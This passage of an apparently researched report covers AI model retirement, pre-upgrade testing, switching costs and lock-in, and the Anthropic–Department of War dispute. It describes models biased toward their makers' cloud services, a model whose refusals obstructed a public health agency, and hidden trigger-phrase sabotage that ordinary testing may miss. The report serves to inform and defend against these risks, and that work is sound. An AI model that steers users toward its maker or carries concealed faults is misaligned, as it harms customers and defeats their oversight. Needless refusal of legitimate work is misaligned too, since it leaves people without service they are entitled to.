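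Pinning is usually the better choice for a system that can make payments, alter records or read private files, as long as the customer tests each new version soon after release and sets a deadline for deciding whether to switch. A person who uses a chat application to draft letters and reads every answer faces much less risk from an alias. The hardest case is a small firm that will never run tests. Pinning only postpones an untested change until the snapshot is retired, and the delay may make that change larger. The firm might do better to follow the alias and limit what the model is allowed to do.

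Customers should keep the old version available for a while after they upgrade, but going back to it can also cause new mistakes. In the study of search judgments, switching from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct answers.

### What to test before upgrading

A useful test compares the two versions inside the customer's own system and includes at least the following:

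1. The real instructions, tools, filters and fallback model. Fable 5.1's results with and without Anthropic's safety instructions show how misleading a test of the bare model can be.
2. Every attack or mistake that has caused trouble before, to check that the old repairs still work.
3. New attacks developed against the new version, since old ones may say little about it.
4. Ordinary work, including harmless requests that look suspicious, with checks on the format of answers and the use of tools. Otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything.
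5. Several runs of each test. If an attack works 5% of the time, a single run will miss it 95% of the time, while 20 runs have a 64% chance of catching it and 59 runs have a 95% chance.
6. A decision, made beforehand, about which new failures would stop the upgrade. One unauthorised payment may matter more than ten badly worded refusals.

The customer also has to check that the runs finish. Attackers succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 3.2% of the time in *INFUSE*, but a spending limit had cut the model's runs short, so the figure isn't evidence of robustness.

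Such testing can be fairly cheap. Running a set of 1,000 tests 20 times costs $300 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price and $1,200 at Fable 5.2's, if each test uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per run. Testing agents that take many steps costs more, and staff still have to write the tests and study the failures. Santos de Moura and colleagues want providers to take on some of this work by comparing each new version with its predecessor for every type of weakness, because an overall improvement can hide a regression.

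## What happens when a provider retires a model

OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after releasing it. Customers who pinned it will then have to switch, whether or not they have tested a replacement. A product that still requests GPT-5 will either stop working or carry on without the answers it needs.

### Why providers retire models

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. A hosted model occupies chips even when few people use it. A model the size of GLM-5.2 would tie up the eight-chip server in the earlier example, which costs about $17,500 a month regardless of use. Google also cited capacity on 18 September 2026, when it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. It said these models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice, then gave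 notice for two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, 45 days later.

In an e-mail to developers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was removing a set of older models to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. Each extra version presumably adds maintenance, because staff have to keep it working with the company's current gateway, filters and billing.

Old versions may also have weaker safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that critics called one version of GPT-4o close to sycophantic. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 more guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the attachments some users had formed. But customers sometimes want the old behaviour. OpenAI (2026) said it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. A successor is not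 always safer, either. Fable 5.1, for example, was less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models has downsides, including for researchers who can no longer compare new models with old ones. It has committed to keeping the weights of retired models and hopes to make the models available again one day.

### How much notice customers get

OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods, while Google's approach is looser. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), Google publishes the earliest date on which it might shut down a stable Gemini model and sets the exact date later.

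| Provider | Promised notice | After the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| Google | An earliest possible date for stable models, 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail or go to a newer model |

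OpenAI gave customers the full six months' notice for GPT-5, but only three months for the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, which it deprecated on 14 October 2026 and will shut down on 14 January 2027. In its list of deprecations, OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. One customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

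Anthropic gives customers close to its minimum notice. On 23 November it announced that it would retire Opus 4.5 in January, exactly 60 days later, and that period included Christmas. But Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each current model. For Fable 5.2 that is 9 November 2027, so a customer who starts using it now can count on having it for almost a year.

Google has sometimes given much less notice. It shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days after announcing the date, and gave 15 days' notice for its Veo 3.0 video model, which wasn't labelled as a preview. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and will replace it on 15 December, after two weeks' notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of software companies' announcements.

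Requests from Argon's customers won't fail, because Google will send them to a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Google has done this with several models since October. This prevents an outage when the two models accept the same requests, but it also turns a name that the customer thought was fixed into something like an alias. When Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October, it began sending requests to 3.8 Flash the same day, so anyone who hadn't already tested 3.8 Flash ended up using it untested. Google gave a month's warning for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the replacement rejects some settings that the old model accepted and has stricter rules for tool calls, so some requests may fail anyway.

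The retirement date can also depend on where the customer bought access. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the version of the service that Google operates. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will retire on 31 March 2026 in one type of deployment on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI will serve the same snapshot until January 2027. A smaller intermediary may give customers little warning. DigitalOcean, which rents out access to many developers' models, normally sends its first e-mail 14 days before a retirement, though it may adjust this to match the developer's schedule.

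### Most repairs come late

Hyungjin Lukas Kim, of Myongji University in South Korea, studied how customers respond when a provider retires a model. Kim searched the code-hosting site GitHub for code changes in which developers appeared to replace a retired model or interface from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kim found 22,555 such changes in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements. Two people checked a sample of 300 and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Many of the others only updated a list of models. Kim corrected the main estimates to account for these false positives.

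For models that had already shut down, an estimated 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The median change came 39 days after shutdown. Of the changes made after shutdown, 9% came within a week and 27% within a month, while 45% took more than three months.

The checkers classified 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no sign of a failure, and 14% as tidying up. These figures suggest that very roughly a third of all genuine migrations were late repairs to products in use, so 82% is not the share of applications that broke. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and only removed its name from the code later. Others may not have noted that the product had failed.

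Customers with more notice were more likely to migrate in time. The share of late migrations was 89% for Anthropic, which gave 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. It was lowest, at 13%, for OpenAI's Assistants API, which closed in August 2026 after a year's notice. Kim estimated that the odds of migrating late are proportional to the notice period raised to the power −1.36, so doubling the notice would reduce the odds by roughly 60%.

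The Assistants API may make notice look more effective than it is. It was an interface for building assistants, not a model, so customers had to rewrite code to leave it, and a task that large encourages planning. Notice made less difference among the models in Kim's data. The uncorrected share of late migrations averaged 87% for the five retirements with 60 to 76 days' notice and 77% for the five with about six to eight months. One model in the second group, an early GPT-4 model that could process images, had a share of 97%. Longer notice probably helps, but many customers still migrate late.

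Some developers may never have seen the notice. Providers e-mail the account that uses the model, which may belong to a contractor who has left. Several developers wrote that they learned of a retirement from an error message. In the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week in the previous two months. Kim suggests that providers put a warning in the model's responses, where software could detect it. OpenAI now offers something similar by providing a shutdown date for each model that a customer's software can look up.

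Experience doesn't seem to help much. Kim found 85 projects that had been through two or more retirements, and 73% of their migrations were late, the same rate for the first retirement as for later ones. They responded faster after the first, with the median delay falling from 45 days to 22. With so small a sample, Kim could have missed a real improvement or decline of up to 13 percentage points in the late rate. Popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones. The few projects that already used a gateway or similar layer between their code and the model were no more likely to be on time either, although their repairs were fairly small.

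Public code may be a poor guide to what happens inside a bank or a hospital. A large company can pay someone to watch for retirements, while many projects on GitHub belong to one person working in their spare time. But a large company may also need several approvals before it can switch models. Kim also sees only repairs, not outages, so the study misses projects whose developers never fixed the problem or fixed it without naming the old model.

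### What the repair takes

For most applications, the repair itself is small. The table gives the median change in Kim's data by type of application.

| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a prompt and uses the answer | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents for the model to read | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

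Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the customer's training doesn't carry over to a new base model. The 693-line figure comes from only 62 cases, though, and among the migrations that the checkers confirmed as genuine, the three more complex types had medians between 224 and 411 lines. OpenAI will also stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4.1 and every version that customers have fine-tuned. A customer who wants OpenAI to train a replacement therefore has to start before the old model is shut down.

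In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit the program's source code because they had written the model's name there instead of in a settings file. Changing the name isn't always enough. For example, Anthropic's newer models return an error if a request changes the temperature, a common setting that controls how random the answers are.

A six-line fix can still change how the product behaves, and few developers seem to test for this. Only 4.5% of the matched changes mentioned tests for comparing the models' answers. A developer rushing to fix a broken product can easily miss that the new model is easier to fool. OpenAI was also due to close its own testing tool, Evals, on 30 November, 11 days before the GPT-5 shutdown. It advises customers to move to Promptfoo, so some have had to do two migrations at once.

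### When a failed check lets everything through

A retirement always takes something out of service. Whether it also weakens security depends on what the model was doing and how the customer's software handles the error. Suppose the insurer uses one model to answer handlers' questions and another to check claims for fraud. If the provider retires the first model, handlers will notice within minutes that they aren't getting answers. The fraud check may fail without anyone noticing. Programmers often write software to catch errors so that one failed request doesn't crash the whole system, and here an error might simply produce an empty result. What happens next depends on how they wrote the rule for paying claims:

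- If the software holds a claim only when the result is "suspicious", it will pay every claim, because an empty result isn't "suspicious".
- If the software pays a claim only when the result is "clear", it will hold every claim, because an empty result isn't "clear".

A check fails open when an error makes it let everything through, and fails closed when an error makes it block everything. A check that fails closed causes an outage, which is expensive but obvious. One that fails open can go unnoticed for a long time. If an insurer's fraud check normally stops 20 bad claims a day and fails open for 30 days before anyone notices, the insurer will pay 600 bad claims.

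The same thing can happen to a filter for harmful content or a scanner for hidden instructions in e-mail. Alerts are harder to protect because a missing alert looks the same as having nothing to report. The customer can send the system a known bad example every hour and have separate software call someone if it doesn't raise an alarm. This test also helps when the provider sends requests to a newer model instead of letting them fail. If the new model writes "this claim looks suspicious" where the old one wrote "suspicious", a rule that requires an exact match will miss it without producing an error.

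The checkers in Kim's study found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%). In these cases, software had turned the provider's error into an apologetic chat message, an empty result or a switch to demonstration mode. One developer found that an app for recognising dog breeds "always returned 'Golden Retriever'". Another found that "AI analysis had been failing silently in production" for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

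None of the failures that Kim quotes involved a security control. They are good evidence that a retirement can break a check without anyone noticing, but they don't show how often one has let fraud or an attack through. A company that discovered such a failure would have good reason not to describe it in public code. Of the quoted cases, the dog-breed app most resembles a security failure, since a fraud check that answered "clear" to everything would fail in the same way.

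A fallback model helps only if the provider still offers it. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a developer posted logs from June 2026 showing that software for reading scanned documents tried two backup models after its main one failed. Google had shut down both backups less than three weeks earlier. Some intermediaries choose the fallback for their customers. According to a reply to alpersoy in *No access to Gemini 3*, an agent stopped working after Google withdrew a Gemini 3 preview, and the platform MindStudio moved its customers' agents to Gemini 3.1. That ended the outage but left the agents running on a model the customers hadn't chosen.

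### The retirements of October 2026

OpenAI carried out one of its largest retirements on 23 October 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted 17 model names, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, several early reasoning models, and six entries for fine-tuned models. OpenAI had announced the date on 22 April, giving customers the six months' notice it had promised. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026), an article in a Brazilian technology magazine, confirmed four days after the shutdown that it had gone ahead.

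There is little evidence of how customers' applications fared. Batista advised developers how to avoid interruptions but didn't report any. Up to late November, no thread title in the deprecations section of OpenAI's forum mentioned an outage on that day. This is weak evidence that things went well, because customers may have complained elsewhere or not yet noticed. For the model retirements in Kim's data with roughly six months' notice, 59% to 97% of migrations came late, often by weeks or months. If October followed the same pattern, many repairs had not yet been made when Batista wrote.

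Customers who read only OpenAI's *Changelog* could also have missed the shutdown. The entry for 23 October announced a feature for scheduling agents' tasks but left out the shutdown, which OpenAI had listed on its separate deprecations page. Digital Matters found that the deprecations page still contained sentences from 2023 telling customers that a retirement would not affect their fine-tuned models. Those sentences applied only to the 2023 retirements, but a customer who searched the page for "fine-tuned" could easily have taken them as current.

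### How long the law requires support

Ordinary software usually lasts longer than a hosted model and keeps working after support ends. Microsoft supported Windows 10 from 2015 to 2025, and computers that ran it still worked when regular support ended. They became easier to attack, because researchers and criminals keep finding flaws after the vendor stops fixing them for most users. When a provider retires a hosted model, software that depends on it may suddenly fail, but nobody can keep running an outdated version with known weaknesses on the provider's servers.

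GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when it is retired. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets a longer minimum support period for much ordinary software. Once its main obligations apply, in December 2027, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU will have to deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.

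The Act mostly doesn't reach a model that customers use only through an API. It covers products, and it treats a remote service as part of a product only if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer designed the service or is responsible for its design. If a provider sells a chat application for customers' computers, the Act probably covers both the application and the model behind it. The provider would then have to fix security flaws in the product, but it could presumably do so by moving users to a newer model. The five-year rule doesn't require it to keep a particular model running.

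The Act may affect the provider's customers more. Suppose a company sells a home security camera that sends pictures to a rented model to recognise intruders. The company didn't design the model, so it probably isn't part of the company's product under the Act, but the company still has to handle flaws in the camera and its software for five years. If each model lasts 16 months, as GPT-5 did, the company will need at least three replacements in that time. Each replacement could change which intruders the camera misses, and the company will have to test it within whatever notice period the provider gives.

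## Can customers leave their provider?

When a provider retires a model, customers using it have to edit their code and test a replacement anyway, so they could switch providers then, but few do. This matters for security because a provider whose customers can't easily leave loses little business by being careless.

### What keeps customers in place

Switching cost is everything a customer must spend or lose to move to another provider. A customer is locked in when this cost keeps it from leaving for a better alternative. The code that calls the model is usually a small part of the switching cost. Customers spend months adjusting their prompts to one model, and Kim cites research in which accuracy fell substantially when people moved prompts to a different model without reworking them. A customer can't take a fine-tuned model to a rival, only the examples used to train it. The customer's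 agents may rely on the provider's own tools for searching files or running code, which a rival may offer in a different form or not at all. A document index built with one company's model usually doesn't work with another's, so the customer has to build a new one.

Customers also face obstacles to leaving that are unrelated to software. A customer that promised to spend a certain amount in return for a discount may still owe the money if it leaves. A bank or hospital has to check a new supplier's security before sending it any data. Staff also learn how a model tends to behave, including which of its answers they need to double-check.

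The table gives invented costs for an insurer with several AI systems. The last column shows what the insurer would have to spend even if it stayed with its provider, to move to the successor model when the provider retires the old one.

| | Changing provider | Moving to the same provider's next model |
|---|---|---|
| Reworking and testing prompts | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Repeating the fine-tuning | $100,000 | $100,000 |
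| Rebuilding agents and tools | $150,000 | $0 |
| Moving and re-indexing documents | $40,000 | $0 |
| Unused spending commitment | $80,000 | $0 |
| Security and legal approval | $50,000 | $0 |
| Retraining staff | $30,000 | $0 |
| Total | $600,000 | $200,000 |

### How much a customer will put up with

In the simplest economic model of switching costs, a customer compares the cost of leaving, C, with the extra cost of staying, e, for each of the T years it plans ahead. It stays as long as

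T × e < C

If switching costs $600,000 and the insurer plans over three years, it will accept up to $200,000 a year in extra costs before it leaves. These costs include higher prices and greater expected losses from security failures. If the provider charges $120,000 a year more than a rival, the insurer will still accept $80,000 a year in extra expected losses. A rise of four percentage points in the annual chance of a $2 million breach would add that much.

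A provider may not be able to raise its prices by the full $200,000, because it doesn't know each customer's switching cost and a high list price drives away new customers, who aren't tied to it yet. It can cut security spending less visibly, and customers who don't notice may stay even after their expected losses have passed the limit.

When a provider retires a model, leaving becomes relatively cheaper. The insurer has to spend $200,000 even if it stays, so changing provider costs only $400,000 more, and the most extra it will pay to stay falls to about $133,000 a year.

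### How many leave

Kim's study of public code found 2,236 migrations away from models that had already shut down in which developers named the new model. Developers switched to a different provider in only 8% of these migrations and added a second provider in another 16%. In most of the rest, they stayed with the provider that had retired their model, typically moving to that model's designated successor. Developers who reported that their product had broken were no more likely to switch than those who didn't.

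Loyalty and lock-in would both produce these figures. A developer who likes Claude and one who is locked into it will both replace an old Claude model with a new one. Telling them apart would require data on what customers do when their provider raises its prices or a rival becomes clearly better.

Heavy lock-in seems unlikely for most of the projects Kim studied. Most were simple products that needed only a few new lines of code, so a developer could try a rival's model in an afternoon. Many developers probably stayed because they were satisfied or because their provider's successor model was the easiest choice. Lack of time may also have kept some from switching. Of the developers who migrated before the shutdown, 13% switched provider, compared with 7% of those who migrated afterwards. Kim treats these rates as the same, but someone repairing a broken product has less time to compare providers.

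Few hobby projects have spending commitments or formal security reviews, so large companies may be tied much more tightly than these figures suggest.

Kim argues that providers could give longer notice before retiring models without losing many customers, since so few leave. The low departure rate also implies that providers lose few customers by giving short notice.

### When a model favours its maker's services

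A model that writes software can create new ties between a customer and a provider through the services it chooses. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models 20 kinds of programming task that needed an outside service, such as file storage or messaging between programs. Several companies offered a suitable service for each task. Ten of the models came from companies that sell such services or have close ties to a seller: Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, and OpenAI through Microsoft. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls.

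Some services are popular with every model, so a raw count would exaggerate the bias. The researchers therefore measured how often a model chose its own maker's services and subtracted how often the controls chose the same ones. They did this first for single pieces of code and then for agents that each built a ten-file project. The table gives the difference in percentage points for four of the models.

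| Model | Single pieces of code | Agent building a project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below zero | +16.3 |

Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their makers across 15,600 pieces of code. The seven models also tested as agents all favoured their makers in those tests. An agent's first choice often carried over to the rest of the project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in later files with unrelated tasks.

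Some of this may be good engineering, since a project with one supplier is simpler to run. But four of the five models that Catal and colleagues could compare with controls kept to the first choice more often than the controls did in the same situation, by 30 to 47 percentage points.

We can't tell from the study why the models behave this way, and it is not evidence that their makers intended it. The study included none of Anthropic's models, and Gemini 2.5 is now old. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone later found it harder to leave. A company whose files are in Google's storage can still rent a model from OpenAI, but each additional Google service it uses makes leaving Google altogether more expensive.

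Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the bias. Naming a specific service for the first file worked better, because the later files mostly used the same one. Developers who care which company they depend on should therefore choose the service themselves before the agent starts.

### Gateways and spare providers

Many providers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a customer can sometimes try a rival by changing little more than an address, a key and a model name. However, prompts written for the old model may not work as well on the new one. A gateway translates requests into the formats that different providers accept and, if the customer wants, redirects them when one provider fails.

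Only 3% of the migrations in Kim's data took place in projects that already had a gateway or similar layer, and another 4% added one. Kim concludes that such a layer makes the repair smaller, but projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines, while those without one added 8. Projects with a layer may be larger, so this difference doesn't show that layers create work.

A gateway is also a valuable target for attackers, because it needs the customer's keys for every provider it connects to. In the LiteLLM attack mentioned earlier, attackers published two malicious versions of this widely used gateway on 24 March 2026 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python software. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers got in through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the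 malicious code searched a computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM says the danger lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the repository, and the first user report came only after 79 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* adds that researchers noticed the attack because a mistake in the malicious code crashed their system. Without that mistake, the attack might have lasted longer.

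The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads, but this is not the number of victims because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. One confirmed victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). A criminal group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Mercor didn't answer questions about the claim.

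Any popular library can carry malicious code, and the attackers also compromised one called telnyx. Customers who installed LiteLLM using its official packaged image escaped the attack because the image specified exact versions of the software it needed. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took the latest version. It recommends fixing exact versions and waiting a few days before installing new ones, except for urgent security repairs. A three-day wait would have avoided this attack. Customers who use a gateway can also reduce the damage by giving it keys with low spending limits and no access to other systems.

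Testing a second provider in advance is expensive because it requires much of the same work as leaving. The insurer in the example would need to rework its prompts, rebuild its agents and get security approval, which make up $350,000 of the $600,000 cost of leaving. It would be reasonable to prepare only its fraud check and the assistant that claims handlers use, and do without the rest in an emergency. The insurer would also have to repeat the tests whenever the second provider retires a model. Preparation is easier with an open-weight model, because the customer can take it to another host.

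### Switching rights in the European Union

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives customers of cloud services the right to switch providers. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) explains that a provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to help the customer move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring the customer's data out.

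The Commission's guidance on switching doesn't mention AI. The Act defines a covered service by whether customers can draw on shared, adjustable computing resources as they need them.

The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a metered API is hard to exclude from the Act, because the customer is in substance buying computing power. Models sold through a cloud company, such as those on Amazon Bedrock, are an even clearer case. A consumer chat application probably falls outside the Act, since its users pay for answers, much as subscribers to a streaming service pay for music. Business chat plans fall in between, and the case for including them is stronger the more control a customer has over its workspace. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide which of these services the Act covers.

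Even where the Act applies, it removes few of the obstacles to switching AI providers. The ban on transfer charges matters most to companies with huge stores of data, and text takes up little space. The team in the earlier price comparison sends and receives about 2.9 billion tokens a year, or roughly 12 gigabytes at four bytes per token. At 10 cents a gigabyte, transferring all of it would cost about $1.20.

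The Act also gives customers no right to a model's weights, as Gauci points out, so they can't take a fine-tuned model with them. The European Commission confirms that the old provider doesn't have to help rebuild the service at the new one. Providers of ready-made software services must offer open interfaces and export data in a common, machine-readable format, but this doesn't make a rival's model respond to prompts the same way.

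Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers may still have to pay for engineers, for running two services during the move, and for ending a fixed-term contract early. A provider can also still charge what it costs to transfer data to a second service that the customer uses in parallel, so the ban on switching fees helps customers who leave more than those who keep a second service as a backup.

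Proposed amendments could entrench some of these costs. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* reports that the member states' draft would state explicitly whether providers may charge early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. The Commission has also proposed exempting smaller providers and custom-made services from the switching rules. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed their position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

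Customers can negotiate some of what the law leaves out. The Commission published voluntary contract clauses for cloud services in October, and Nordqvist advises customers to ask what they can export, in which formats and for how long, and to try an export before renewing. Contracts for AI services should also cover model retirements. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so a customer that gives two months' notice to leave on the day of the announcement could lose the old model before the 30-day move begins. The insurer could ask for longer notice and for the right to leave without penalty if the provider retires a model it uses. In the example, the right to leave without penalty would release the insurer from the $80,000 left on its spending commitment and cut the extra cost of leaving at a retirement from $400,000 to $320,000.

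## Can a provider alter or disable a model already in use?

A customer with a good exit clause may still worry that its provider will disable a model or secretly change its behavior while the customer is relying on it. Two American courts considered this risk in 2026, after the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) banned Anthropic's Claude from its systems. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't reach the copies of Claude the military was already running. But an appeals court upheld the ban, largely because Anthropic would train the versions that replaced them.

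### How two use limits led to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the usage policy for this work was looser than Anthropic's commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. The Department didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

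That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with information about Americans. The Department didn't want a supplier to be able to veto lawful military decisions. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

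Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* notes that, taken literally, this barred a firm with Claude in its customer-service chatbot from being a defence contractor. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. A few days later, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems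 within 180 days, or by about the start of September.

Some civilian agencies had much less time. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration. For these customers, the government itself caused the sudden loss of service that the Department said it feared.

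### Changing a copy already delivered

The Department's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Department had crossed one of Anthropic's red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

With Claude Gov, Anthropic handed a finished model to the Department or one of its main contractors. The Department and outside cloud companies then tested the model without Anthropic's supervision, and the Department decided whether to approve it. Once the model was in use, Anthropic couldn't access it, alter it, shut it down or patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, the company had to train a new model, which then went through the same tests.

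Anthropic couldn't read the Department's prompts either. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but the company had no access to the scores, and the tool couldn't block anything. So Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two contractual prohibitions and no direct way to see whether the Department was obeying them.

This account comes from Anthropic's executives, who had an interest in giving it. But the Department and its contractors ran the systems and could have produced evidence of any back door they found. They produced none, and the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, so the California court treated the point as undisputed. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the same claim to the appeals court.

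The finding covers only Anthropic. A company that operated the servers running Claude Gov could presumably have turned them off, so the Department still had to trust its cloud companies and contractors.

Most customers are in a weaker position because the provider runs the model for them. This allowed Anthropic to shut off two hosted models for everyone after the government's order in June 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, had a milder problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests and the agency needed Anthropic's help to make the model suitable for its work.

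### Shaping the next version

A static copy protects a customer only while it is good enough. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington said that everyone knew the Department would need a newer model within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas later wrote in the majority opinion that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

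Anthropic clearly has this power. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written set of principles. It also reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The commercial model's refusals at the public health agency are one such case, though nothing suggests Anthropic intended to obstruct the agency.

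The Department can limit this power by testing each new version before using it. Its testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with those of people and earlier models. The California court noted that the government never explained in its official record why such tests wouldn't catch hidden biases. The government's lawyers answered that AI is opaque, so a new model might contain a change that is hard to detect. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

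Testing is much better at detecting open restrictions than sabotage. If a developer has trained a model to refuse a military task, the customer can usually find out by asking the model to do it. But if a model misbehaves at random on one request in 10,000, a set of 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and it takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault appears only after a particular phrase that no tester thinks of, even a million ordinary tests may miss it. The customer might not notice a hidden fault after deployment either, since it could make the system easier to attack while the system keeps working.

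But hidden sabotage is possible in principle with every closed model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model. The government still claimed that it couldn't trust Anthropic, but the court found no articulable reason to believe that the company had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to. The possibility of sabotage is therefore poor evidence against one supplier in particular.

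A provider also has less immediate control through training than it would through a remote switch. If the Department dislikes a new version, it can keep running the one it has tested while it looks for a replacement. It loses some capability by waiting, but its operations aren't interrupted.

### Refusing further service

A provider can also stop supplying new versions, decline to renew a contract, or claim that the customer has broken the usage rules. Michael's memo said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, a data company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software.

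The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The government didn't dispute that Amodei had told the Department before the ban that the company had no objection to the use in question, and Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop it. Amodei also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier if it decided Claude didn't suit its needs.

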